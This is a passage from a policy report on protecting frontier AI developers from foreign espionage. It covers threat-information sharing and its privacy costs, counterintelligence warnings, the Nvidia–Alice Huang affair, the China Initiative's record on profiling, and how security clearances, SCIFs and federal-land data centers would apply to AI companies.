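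In 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that 14 agencies used 11 different methods to share threat information with operators of critical infrastructure. Persistent problems included slow delivery and limits on sharing classified information.

These results are weaker evidence about AI companies than they seem, because an automated feed serves thousands of organizations, while only a handful of companies train frontier models. An agency could keep a trusted contact at each one. Volume is also a poor measure of value, since one precise warning can be more useful than a long list of outdated addresses. Better measures would be how often a warning led a developer to find an intruder it had missed, and how many days the warning took to arrive. No agency has published such figures for AI developers.

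### The privacy objection

Civil liberties groups opposed the 2015 Act because it lets companies pass information to the government despite privacy laws. A company has to remove only the unrelated personal details it knows about, and information reported to Homeland Security can reach the NSA and the FBI. Officials may also use it to investigate some crimes unrelated to hacking. Senator Ron Wyden, who voted against the Act, warned that a sharing law without adequate privacy protections was a surveillance bill.

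Supporters reply that sharing is voluntary, that Homeland Security also checks reports for personal details, and that most indicators are technical. An address used by a hacking group or the signature of a malicious file usually reveals little about an ordinary person.

That reply is weaker for AI companies. To show that an account is distilling a model, a developer may want to share the account's prompts, which can include details about a person's health, work and relationships. If the developer has flagged the wrong account, an innocent customer's conversations could end up with a competitor or the FBI. Developers can avoid most of this risk by sharing payment traces, network routes and usage patterns instead of conversations. They would lose some evidence, because prompts can show which capability a distiller is trying to copy, but they rarely need the full text to recognize that several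 accounts belong to the same operation.

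## How do counterintelligence agencies protect AI staff, and who bears the cost?

Lists of hostile internet addresses are little use against a foreign intelligence service that befriends an engineer, because nothing looks wrong on the company's network when an employee with a valid password opens a file they are allowed to see. Agencies then have to warn people about other people, which is slower than sharing addresses and does more harm if the agency is mistaken.

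### How a foreign service recruits someone

Recruiters usually spend weeks or months building trust before they ask for secrets. Former FBI operative Eric O'Neill told Fortune that an approach may start at a conference, through a business introduction, over drinks or on a dating app (Ma, 2026, *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*). His warning signs include a relationship that moves unusually fast, repeated questions about sensitive business and requests to meet influential colleagues. Romance is one of several ways to build trust, and *The Truth About Honey Traps* (Feinberg, 2026) describes it as less exotic than its reputation.

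A case from the aircraft industry shows the usual sequence. In 2017, Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, arranged for an engineer at GE Aviation to give a talk at a Chinese university. The hosts paid the engineer $3,500 plus travel costs. Xu later asked for technical details and then for a list of the files on the engineer's work laptop. By then the FBI had contacted GE, and the engineer was cooperating. Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018 when he traveled to Belgium to meet the engineer. A US court sentenced Xu to 20 years in prison, and he returned to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

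Some intelligence services pressure people through their relatives. In a case that ended in convictions in 2023, people working for China flew a former Chinese official's elderly father to New Jersey to press the official to return to China. The same pressure could work on an AI researcher whose parents live in China.

Other services get their own people hired instead of recruiting existing employees. North Korean programmers have used stolen American identities to get remote work. An accomplice in the United States keeps the company's laptop at home so that the worker appears to log in from there. One such accomplice, Christina Chapman of Arizona, helped North Koreans get jobs at 309 US companies and was sentenced in 2025 to eight and a half years in prison. Most of these workers aimed to earn money for their government, but some also stole data.

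### What the state can do, and what it tells the company

The mildest response is a defensive briefing, in which FBI agents tell a person or company that a foreign service may target them and explain how to recognize an approach. If agents have evidence about a particular contact, they may name that contact to the target. They can also investigate, using methods such as interviews, physical surveillance and court-approved wiretaps. The State Department can expel a suspected spy who has diplomatic status, and immigration officers can try to remove other foreign suspects. Prosecution is the most severe response and often the hardest, because the government may have to reveal in court how it learned of the spying.

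A specific warning can be enough to end a suspected operative's contact with a target. Around 2015, FBI agents briefed Representative Eric Swalwell about Christine Fang, a suspected Chinese operative who had helped raise money for his campaign. Axios reported in 2020 that Swalwell cut off contact and Fang left the country.

US intelligence agencies have a formal duty to warn people of plans to kill, seriously injure or kidnap them, but that duty does not cover espionage. The FBI has its own policy of notifying hacking victims. Agencies largely use their own judgment in deciding whether to warn the target of a human spy.

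As with warnings about hacking, the FBI can describe a foreign intelligence service's methods but protects its sources. It also usually doesn't disclose what was said in intercepted conversations or whether it has opened an investigation. Agents may hesitate to name an employee who has not been charged, since the company might fire an innocent person or alert a guilty one.

If an FBI agent tells a developer's security chief only that someone on a team of 40 is in contact with Chinese intelligence, the chief can review file access for all 40 or guess who it is. Guessing will probably direct suspicion at team members born in China, even though the person responsible could be an American with gambling debts. A vague warning protects the FBI's sources but shifts some of the risk onto innocent employees.

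### The Nvidia affair

Nvidia supplies most of the chips that frontier developers use to train models. A foreign intelligence service could also approach a developer's chief executive the way China allegedly approached Nvidia's.

Alice Huang, a Chinese national, was an executive at Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore. She is not related to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Megaspeed reportedly bought about $4.8 billion in Nvidia hardware (Castro, 2026, *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*). The Commerce and Justice departments have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed sent chips to places where US rules forbid them (Paoletto, 2026, *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang*). US intelligence officials also came to suspect that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited Alice Huang, though either suspicion could be true without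 the other.

Senior officials reportedly knew of the spying suspicion long before the public did. *What did Trump admin know about Nvidia spy claims?* (Cameron, 2026) compiles accounts from Axios and the New York Times, which rely on unnamed sources. According to these accounts, officials briefed President Trump about the relationship roughly a year before the scandal. In May 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly oversaw a classified memo on Alice Huang, which also went to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Rubio then reportedly told Trump, on the way to a state visit in China, that the American close to her was Jensen Huang, who was on the same trip.

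It is unclear whether any official warned Jensen Huang or Nvidia's board. Jensen Huang says he learned of the suspicion from the New York Times, according to *FBI Opens Criminal Investigation Into Nvidia* (Tangermann, 2026). The headline is misleading because the article describes an investigation of Alice Huang.

When the allegation became public on October 29, Nvidia described the contact between Alice Huang and Jensen Huang as ordinary business, according to Free Press Journal's *Alice Huang, Close Friend Of Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026). About ten days later, Jensen Huang admitted to staff that he had had an affair. According to CSET's *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026), Nvidia's board began an independent investigation and said it had no reason to believe that company secrets or national security information had been compromised. Jensen Huang resigned on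 November 12.

The board turned down Huang's offer to return, then reversed itself within days. Huamani and Madhani (2026), in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, report that Trump called for the reinstatement and took credit for it. The board voted unanimously on November 23, according to Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*. Vice President JD Vance had worked to get the board assurances that the administration did not consider Huang a security threat and that he did not face criminal charges. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure* (2026) reports that independent directors are still investigating whether a foreign intelligence service targeted him.

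In early December, House members questioned Huang for nearly 12 hours and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, for nine. Huang then appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. According to the Associated Press's *NVIDIA CEO faces Senate hearing over spy scandal* (2026), he conceded that smugglers were probably getting Nvidia chips into China and said his lawyers had told him he did not have to disclose the relationship for his security clearance. He also said he had to take security "more seriously" and that Nvidia's chief security officer would now report directly to him.

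Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away'* (2026) reports that Teter's testimony conflicted with Jensen Huang's on when Huang learned that Nvidia had blocked sales to Megaspeed in 2025. Three days after the hearing, CBS News' *DOJ investigating Alice Huang for potential foreign agent violations, sources say* (2026) reported a new Justice Department investigation, separate from the one into chip exports, into whether Alice Huang violated a law that requires people who do certain kinds of work for foreign governments to register.

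The main claims still in dispute are these:

| Claim | Who makes it | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese intelligence recruited Alice Huang | Unnamed US officials | China denies it, and Jensen Huang says he had no evidence of it |
| She passed on information about Nvidia | Unnamed US officials | Jensen Huang denies giving her confidential information |
| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | US investigators suspect it | Megaspeed denies wrongdoing |
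| Trump knew of the suspicion before the May trip | Unnamed sources | Trump denies it |
| Jensen Huang knew at once about the 2025 sales block | Teter, under oath | Huang, under oath, says he learned "quite a bit later" |

If the reports about the briefings are right, officials left the likely target uninformed for months. During the May trip, Alice Huang asked Jensen Huang for a government relations job at Nvidia. Representative Gregory Meeks told reporters that Teter had testified to this and, as Meeks recalled, had urged Jensen Huang not to hire her. A briefing would have given him a much stronger reason to refuse and to end contact. Investigators may have stayed silent to protect their surveillance, or because they were not yet sure they could trust him. Either reason would be defensible, but no official has publicly given either.

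A source can be useful without handing over chip designs. *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* (Gooding, 2026) reports that the chairmen of the two House committees said Teter's interview raised questions about Nvidia contacting the US government after Alice Huang asked about Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed. If that request came from someone working for China, an executive's access to officials would have been as useful to China as the executive's knowledge of chips.

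The reinstatement shows a further weakness. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that a Justice Department official said on the day of the Senate hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. But a person can be a security risk without breaking the law, and the board needed to know about security risks as well as wrongdoing. It got its assurances from an administration whose president was publicly campaigning for Huang's return, so directors could not easily tell a professional security judgment from a political preference.

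### Is government help one-sided?

Some executives complain that government help often runs one way, while military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage*). Michael Casey, who led the National Counterintelligence and Security Center under Biden, had already criticized officials who "read our talking points to the people in the Valley" and then leave, according to ABC News' *Top US official warns of 'large uptick' in foreign spies*. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2017), a think tank, found that the FBI and three departments were running overlapping outreach programs to companies and proposed replacing them with one hub.

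Limited expertise is part of the problem. The Cipher Brief's *Facing Threats in the 'Fourth Era' of American Counterintelligence* says agencies know relatively little about AI and other contested technologies. An agent who cannot tell a valuable training method from a routine script will struggle to judge what a suspicious employee has taken. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

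Officials and former officials have complaints too. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Economic Espionage* observes that security spending uses money that could go toward growth, and that shareholders push companies into risky markets. Lyons (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that companies treat Chinese espionage as a compliance issue because executives plan by the quarter, while a spying operation can last five years.

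Frontier developers look less complacent than that. Ma cites data showing that Anthropic made 33 counterintelligence hires in 2026, up from 14 the year before, and OpenAI made 22, up from nine. Former intelligence officers can interpret a warning, but they no longer have an agency's powers, and some may be the people the agencies most needed to keep.

### What should change after Nvidia?

In *Ramping Up Corporate Counterintelligence* (2026), law professors Ashley Deeks and Kristen Eichensehr want Congress to investigate whether there are "other Nvidias," important companies that don't know they are at risk of espionage. They also want Congress to push the executive branch and companies to improve their defenses.

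For each major AI company, the intelligence committees could start by asking the FBI in closed session when it first had evidence that a foreign service was targeting someone there, and when it told the company. A delay of two weeks would be reassuring, but the FBI would need to explain one of a year. If the answers leaked, they could ruin an innocent executive or end a useful surveillance operation.

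An article in The Cipher Brief suggests that Congress let the Justice Department fund legal support for companies that lose secrets to spies. *The Nvidia Controversy Should Put Corporations on High Alert* (Gonawela, 2026) argues that protecting executives and planning for their sudden departure are now matters of national security.

Two think tanks warned against overreacting. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, pointed out that an attempt to recruit someone does not prove that anyone stole technology or that export controls failed. Spying, smuggling, conflicts of interest and personal misconduct need different evidence and remedies. Castro, writing for ITIF, argued that Nvidia had already lost its chief executive and investors had lost hundreds of billions of dollars because of the affair, and that broad new export limits would help Chinese chipmakers.

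Castro's argument is mainly about export bills and gives no reason to oppose faster warnings to companies. CSET's point applies more widely, because officials who treat every link to China as possible espionage will investigate many people who have done nothing wrong. Critics say a Justice Department program has already done this.

### The China Initiative

The department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute trade-secret theft, hacking and other threats connected to China, and ended it in February 2022. It never published a full list of cases, so reporters at MIT Technology Review compiled one from court records and official announcements. Their investigation, published in December 2021, counted 77 cases against 148 people:

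- 130 defendants, or 88 percent, were of Chinese heritage.
- 40 defendants, or 27 percent, had pleaded guilty or been convicted.
- 19 cases, or 25 percent, included charges under the Economic Espionage Act.

Many of the later cases were about "research integrity." Prosecutors in these cases typically accused academics of hiding Chinese jobs or funding on official forms, not of giving secrets to China.

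Pending cases lowered the conviction rate, as did hackers who stayed in China, where the United States could not try them. The share of Chinese defendants does not prove bias, since the program was about China and Chinese services often approach people with family or professional ties there. Comparing what happened to defendants after they were charged gives better evidence. Andrew Kim, a legal scholar, examined a sample of Economic Espionage Act cases from 1997 to 2015, before the initiative began. Among defendants with Chinese names, 21 percent were not convicted of spying or another serious crime, compared with 11 percent of those with Western names. Some of those people may have been guilty, but the gap suggests that prosecutors brought weaker cases against Chinese defendants.

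Agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021. Prosecutors said he had hidden Chinese affiliations when applying for an Energy Department grant. They dropped all charges a year later, after officials said the department's forms had not required him to disclose those affiliations.

Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, was the first academic to go to trial under the initiative. Agents had followed Hu and his son for nearly two years and found no spying. Prosecutors instead charged Hu with defrauding NASA by concealing a part-time post at a Beijing university. At trial, an FBI agent admitted using false information about Hu's supposed ties to the Chinese military. The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted Hu, finding no evidence that he intended to defraud NASA. The university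 had fired Hu but later reinstated him.

The government had a serious defense of the program. The department said that about 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and Xu's case was part of the initiative. When Assistant Attorney General Matthew Olsen ended the program, he said a review had persuaded him that real security concerns had driven its cases. But he conceded that grouping them under China's name had created a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. Olsen promised to supervise research cases more closely and pay more attention to whether a false statement was deliberate and important.

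Some members of Congress want the program back. The House voted to restore it in September 2024, but the Senate did not act. In 2025, House appropriators called for its return in their Justice Department budget plans, but Congress left the provision out of the final spending law in January 2026. The administration has also considered nationality-based measures that do not go through the courts. In May 2025, Rubio said the government would "aggressively" revoke the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields, but three months later Trump said 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome.

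### Did researchers leave?

In 2021, the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organization, and the University of Arizona surveyed 1,949 scientists at 83 US universities. About 51 percent of the scientists of Chinese descent felt considerable fear or anxiety about government surveillance, compared with 12 percent of the others.

Yu Xie and colleagues, in *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. They found that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 61 percent had considered leaving the country, and 45 percent of those with federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more. Frightened people may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower. Still, 89 percent wanted to contribute to US leadership in science.

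Researchers tracked scientists of Chinese descent through the institutions listed on their publications. A 2024 brief from Stanford's Center on China's Economy and Institutions reports that 900 left the United States in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021. Departures rose 75 percent after the China Initiative began in 2018, and about two-thirds of those leaving went to China. The initiative was probably one cause, but departures were already rising before it began, and the pandemic and better-funded Chinese universities also encouraged people to go.

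Ruixue Jia and colleagues (2024) used a stronger design to study a related crackdown by the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research. Their study followed more than 113,000 US scientists and found that, after the investigations began, those who had collaborated with researchers in China became less productive relative to those who had collaborated with researchers in other countries. The pandemic affected both groups, so it is a less likely explanation, though it may have disrupted work with China more.

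AI depends heavily on the people most exposed to these programs. MacroPolo, a former think tank, studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top fifth of researchers working at US institutions, 38 percent earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. These figures show where people studied, not where they were born, and conference papers leave out much of the secret work inside companies.

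So far, few of the best-established AI researchers seem to have left. In 2025, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers who had been working at US institutions in 2019 were still at US institutions. The loss was about 2 percent a year, over a period that included most of the China Initiative. But the sample is small and excludes students who decided never to come.

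### Looking at conduct instead of origin

Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees, of whom 1,500 were born in China. Suppose also that ten employees spy for foreign governments, and seven of those ten were born in China. If investigators examined every employee born in China without error, they would find seven spies, miss three and investigate 1,493 innocent people.

Suppose they instead investigate anyone who copies unusual amounts of data or hides foreign payments. If this rule catches 60 percent of spies and wrongly flags 1 percent of other employees, they find six spies and investigate about 50 innocent people. Also investigating everyone else born in China would find about three more spies, but it would subject nearly 1,500 more innocent people to investigation. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how ignoring origin can leave more spies undetected while sparing many innocent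 staff from investigation.

Several safeguards would put this approach into practice, at different costs:

- Developers could log and limit copying for all staff. This would catch someone like Linwei Ding, but not an employee who memorizes a method and describes it over dinner.
- They could require everyone in a sensitive job to report foreign payments and close foreign contacts, with a chance to correct honest mistakes. Spies would lie, though investigators could later use the lie as evidence.
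- Prosecutors could leave minor errors on forms to employers and funding agencies. They would lose a way to put pressure on suspects whom they cannot charge with spying.
- An outside auditor could check whether investigators open weaker cases against some groups. The auditor would need access to secret files but could publish totals, so the cost in detection would be small.

Compensating innocent people who are charged would hardly reduce agencies' ability to detect spying. Under federal law, a defendant who wins can recover legal fees only if a judge finds that the prosecution was vexatious, frivolous or in bad faith, and few defendants can show that. Most innocent defendants therefore pay for their own defense unless an employer pays, as MIT did for Chen.

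## What do security clearances and classified facilities involve?

A security clearance is a government finding that a person or company may receive classified information. If an FBI agent knows that a foreign intelligence service has approached a particular engineer, the agent can usually share the details only with someone who has a clearance. A company's clearance does not certify that it protects its own secrets well.

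People who want clearances for AI developers may want them for any of three purposes: to let staff receive secret warnings, to let the government vet the people who can access the weights, or to let the company do classified work for an agency. The clearance system was designed for classified work and suits the other two purposes less well.

### How a company gets cleared

Private companies hold classified information under the National Industrial Security Program (NISP). The rules are in the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020). A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance, according to eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, the government's online text of the rule. The process has roughly five steps:

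1. A government agency, or a contractor that already holds a clearance, sponsors the company because it needs classified information for a contract, an agreement or a bid.
2. The company names a senior manager, a facility security officer and an official responsible for insider threats. All three must get clearances and keep them.
3. The company discloses its foreign ties, and the government checks for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI).
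4. DCSA, which handles most companies, decides whether to grant the clearance. It may grant a temporary one first.
5. If the company wants to store classified material on its own premises, it needs a separate approval.

Other executives can sometimes remain uncleared if the board formally excludes them from classified information.

DCSA then inspects the company periodically. Inspectors check how it handles classified material, interview employees and give it a rating. According to *NISPOM in 2026*, a guide from a recruitment site, the company must also report suspected espionage to the FBI in writing, and tell the government about suspicious contacts and damaging information about cleared employees. An uncleared developer generally has no such duties, although such reports could help the FBI notice that one foreign intelligence service was approaching staff at several companies.

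A facility clearance may cover only a small part of a developer. The government assesses parent companies and subsidiaries separately, so a developer could set up a cleared subsidiary for government work and leave the laboratory that trains its models outside the clearance program. Inspectors would then examine how the subsidiary protects government files, but they would not check the parent's security for its model weights.

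### How a person gets cleared

A cleared company can ask DCSA to clear an employee who needs classified information for a contract. The employee fills in a form, the SF 86, about past homes and jobs, foreign relatives and travel, debts, drug use and criminal record. Investigators check the answers against records and may interview the employee and people who know them. Top Secret clearances require a more thorough investigation than Secret ones, and some agencies also require a polygraph.

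An adjudicator then decides the case under 13 guidelines on subjects such as foreign influence, finances, drug use and past handling of protected information. The adjudicator weighs the whole record, and few facts rule a person out automatically. For example, a naturalized American engineer whose parents live in Shanghai can get a clearance, but has a harder case than a colleague whose parents live in Ohio.

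Even after a favorable decision, the employee must sign a nondisclosure agreement and may see only the classified information the job requires. Cleared employees must also report foreign travel and certain foreign contacts.

The government used to reinvestigate cleared people about every five years. It now uses continuous vetting, in which automated checks of criminal, financial and other records produce alerts for officials to review. About 984,000 contractor employees are enrolled, according to ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site. Contractors complained to DCSA that they had no reliable timetable for resolving alerts, and that an open alert could stop an employee from moving to a new project.

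### How long it takes

Published waiting times vary because they measure different things.

| What the figure measures | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors, whole process, all cases (reported after April–June 2026) | 197 days | 243 days |
| Contractors, whole process, fastest 90 percent (October–December 2025) | 156 days | 227 days |
| Whole government, whole process, fastest 90 percent (October–December 2025) | 92 days | 205 days |
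| Investigation stage only, fastest 90 percent (January–March 2026) | 44 days | 57 days |

The 2025 contractor figures come from ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026), and the government-wide ones come from *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)* by the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting. The council announced in its *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* that the investigation times were the fastest in more than a decade. The government-wide averages include a very large number of military recruits, as ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) points out, so they are a poor guide for a company.

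An AI developer should plan around the top row of the table, where a Top Secret application took 20 days to prepare, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate. Faster investigations would shorten only the 97-day stage, which is less than half of the wait.

DCSA's queue of pending investigations also grew, from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. All these figures may be unreliable. A December 2025 GAO review found that 86 percent of agencies' data on vetting times was inaccurate, according to *What DCSA Actually Does*, another recruitment guide.

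Before making a final decision, the government can grant a citizen temporary eligibility, normally for up to a year, if it has found nothing damaging.

### Why a developer cannot simply clear its staff

Under the rules on eCFR, even a company with a sponsor may request clearances only for people whose access is "essential" to a classified contract. It must keep the number to a minimum and may not build up "a cache of cleared employees." Model weights are the developer's own property and not normally classified, so handling them does not qualify an employee for a clearance.

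The restriction exists because each clearance takes investigators' time and creates another person who might leak government secrets, and because companies would otherwise be tempted to clear staff in advance to win contracts.

Two exceptions could help developers a little.

**Critical infrastructure.** The Department of Homeland Security can grant clearances to people at companies that run critical infrastructure, so that it can share classified information with them about hacking. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *DHS CCIPP*, the department takes on much of the work that a company's security officer would otherwise do. An older DHS privacy assessment describes a similar program in which the department sponsors individual company officials. A developer might qualify through the information technology sector, since AI is not a critical infrastructure sector of its own. The program is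 meant for people who receive warnings, and a developer could not use it to vet hundreds of engineers.

**Limited access for non-citizens.** Foreign nationals, including permanent residents, cannot get an ordinary clearance. The government can instead grant a Limited Access Authorization to someone with rare skills that a specific contract urgently needs, if no suitable citizen is readily available. According to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, the authorization covers one program, ends with it, and allows access no higher than Secret. The company must first obtain either an export license or a ruling that the information may be disclosed to the person. The applicant then undergoes an investigation as deep as the one for a Top Secret clearance.

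The authorization never covers intelligence information. A Canadian head of security at a US developer could therefore use it to work on a Secret contract, but not to read an intelligence report about spies targeting the company.

An agency might also be able to use a security partnership under NSPM-11 as the basis for clearing a few of a developer's security staff. The rules allow sponsorship for an "agreement" as well as a contract, and they let an agency request a limited facility clearance for one narrow purpose. The agency would still have to show that the partnership required classified information.

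### What a SCIF requires

The most closely held intelligence can be discussed and stored only in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), which may be one room or a whole building. A company needs a government sponsor to begin the process. An intelligence agency's accrediting official then approves the plans before construction and inspects the finished facility.

The main requirements are:

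- **Construction.** Walls run from the real floor to the real ceiling and block sound well enough that people outside cannot understand a conversation. Builders fit barriers in large air ducts and, where there is a risk of electronic eavesdropping, add shielding.
- **Access control.** The entrance has an approved lock, alarms cover the space when it is empty, and guards or police must respond within minutes. Staff check that each visitor has the right clearance and a reason to enter.
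- **No personal devices.** People leave phones, smart watches and laptops outside. Medical devices such as hearing aids may need approval.
- **Separate networks.** Classified computers do not connect to the internet or the company's ordinary network, and staff control every transfer of files between them.

There is no official price for a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). Builders commonly quote several hundred dollars per square foot, and some quote more than $1,000. At $500 to $1,000 per square foot, a 1,000-square-foot suite would cost $500,000 to $1 million before computers and guards, a trivial sum for a frontier developer. Accreditation commonly adds months, and the daily inconvenience is probably a greater burden than the cost of the building. Researchers in a SCIF cannot look something up on their phones, paste code from the internet or talk to an uncleared colleague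 about their work.

These rules would have made some known incidents harder to carry out. A ban on electronics and regular room searches might have exposed the recorder in OpenAI's conference room sooner, and a separate network would have blocked Linwei Ding's uploads.

But a developer cannot put its whole business in a SCIF. It trains models on tens of thousands of chips and sells access to those models over the internet, a connection that a SCIF is meant to prevent. A SCIF suits briefings, small research projects and copies of a model that only the government uses.

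### What developers have, and what they want

Frontier models already run on classified networks. In 2024, Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on a Top Secret cloud cut off from the internet, and Anthropic began offering Claude to defense and intelligence agencies on a Secret-level system run with Palantir and Amazon. In 2025, OpenAI installed a model's weights on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Cleared staff at cloud companies and agencies can do much of the work on such systems, so a developer may need few cleared people of its own.

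Developers do not publish how many of their employees hold clearances, but some of their leaders know the clearance system. Constantin reports that OpenAI's security chief spent nearly 24 years at the FBI and that its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. However, former officials do not necessarily keep their clearances, and an advisory seat alone does not justify access to secret reports.

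In a March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic (2025) asked the government to "expedite security clearances for industry professionals to aid collaboration." It also asked for classified and unclassified channels for developers and intelligence agencies to exchange information about threats, including foreign misuse of models. That January, OpenAI had similarly proposed threat briefings for AI companies and help in getting access to classified computing clusters. Both companies mainly wanted information and cooperation, and neither asked the government to vet everyone who could access its weights.

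A developer that relies on government contracts for its clearances could lose access to classified warnings if it falls out with its government sponsor, even though foreign spies would be as interested in it as before. Under NISP rules, the government can end a company's clearance once the company no longer needs classified information. Fortune (2026) reports that the government blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026, but whether any clearances lapsed as a result is not public.

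### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 3,000 employees and 300 posts with access to the weights. Foreign nationals make up 30 percent of the employees and hold the same share of those posts. Suppose also that the government agrees to sponsor Top Secret clearances for all 300 posts, which it could not normally do under current rules.

The 90 foreign nationals in those posts could not apply. If the other 210 all applied on January 4, 2027, and DCSA handled their cases in parallel at its recent average speed, their clearances would arrive around September 4 on average, though some would take much longer. The applications would add only about 0.1 percent to DCSA's queue, so the volume would not be a problem. If the government refused 3 percent, or about six people, 204 of the 300 could stay and the developer would have to replace or reassign 96.

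Delays would continue after the first round of clearances. If 15 percent of the 300 people left each year, the developer would need 45 cleared replacements a year. With a wait of 243 days, about 30 posts would lack a cleared person at any time, unless the developer could use temporary clearances or hire people who were already cleared.

Cutting the clearance wait to 60 days would reduce the number of posts waiting because of turnover from 30 to about seven, but the 90 foreign nationals would still be excluded. Their 30 percent share is an assumption, and it may be higher among researchers. If foreign nationals held half of the posts, only about 145 of the 300 people could stay.

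In June 2026, a US government directive barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying, but it did not say how many employees lost access. Two weeks later, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of companies that defend computer networks and run infrastructure.

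### How well does a clearance serve each purpose?

Clearances work well for letting a developer receive classified warnings. The developer might need only five or ten cleared people, who could read reports in a government office if the company had no secure facility (SCIF) of its own. Cleared people are more useful if they can act on a warning themselves. The head of infrastructure can cut off a compromised system, whereas a lobbyist would have to persuade an engineer to do it without explaining why. At least two of the cleared people should have the authority to cut off systems, since the warning could concern one of them.

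A clearance is a poor tool for vetting people who can access the weights, because it excludes non-citizens and the employer learns very little from it. The employer finds out whether the government approved the person, but usually not what investigators found. The company's security officer may review an employee's SF 86 only to check that it is complete, and may not share the answers within the company or use them for anything else.

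The government has information that companies lack, including intelligence files. A citizens-only rule would also have kept Ding out of a cleared job, and presumably Alfozan, the engineer charged over the OpenAI recorder. But two cases are little evidence for excluding thousands of people. Clearance checks can also miss things, such as the relationship that Jensen Huang's lawyers reportedly told him he didn't need to disclose.

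A developer could start by reducing the number of posts with access to the weights, say from 300 to 60, without needing anyone's permission. The government could then check the people in those 60 posts, including foreign nationals, against its files, perhaps under the vetting help that NSPM-11 offers. Such checks would need safeguards, because an engineer who lost a job over an informal warning might never learn why, whereas people who are refused a clearance can generally see the reasons and appeal. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NSA is nevertheless considering a clearance requirement for AI research on cryptography. That requirement would exclude most foreign researchers.

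Clearances are best suited to classified contracts. An agency cannot give a company classified data without them, and the accompanying rules on storage, reporting and inspection are designed to protect that data. These rules do much less to protect the developer's own assets. A model on a Top Secret network may have nearly the same weights as the version the company sells to the public, so a spy could try to steal the commercial copy instead.

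## Would data centers on government land be safer?

A developer cannot fit its training into a SCIF, but the federal government owns sites large enough for a data center, and some have fences and armed guards. Presidents Biden and Trump both offered such land to AI companies, but Trump dropped the security conditions Biden had attached.

### Two orders on federal land

Biden signed his order on January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office. The Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) gives the text. The Defense and Energy departments each had to look for at least three sites where companies could build frontier data centers, with full operation by the end of 2027. Applicants had to submit a security plan, including rules on who and what could enter the site. As far as the law and national security allowed, leases were to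 require that the tenant:

- follow federal standards for digital, physical and supply-chain security, which would cover model weights;
- report its investors and limit the role of any that either department considered a security risk;
- agree to joint testing of its models with the AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation;
- offer models to the government for national security work, at market rates or better;
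- pay all the costs, including a market rent.

The Defense Department also had a year to write rules for protecting the chips and other hardware on its sites, with penalties for violations. A developer could avoid all of these conditions by building on private land. The agencies never chose a tenant under the order, so nobody found out how well the conditions would work.

The Trump administration's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) revoked Biden's order in July 2025. It told the Interior and Energy departments to offer sites and allowed the Defense Department to lease land on bases "subject to security and force protection considerations," but it set no security conditions for a tenant's models. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) objected to the diversity and climate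 requirements in Biden's order, not to its security terms. Agencies can still write security terms into individual leases, but they are no longer instructed to.

### What has happened at the sites

In July 2025 the Energy Department picked four sites for data centers, all with a history of nuclear work. It later added Portsmouth, a former uranium plant in Ohio.

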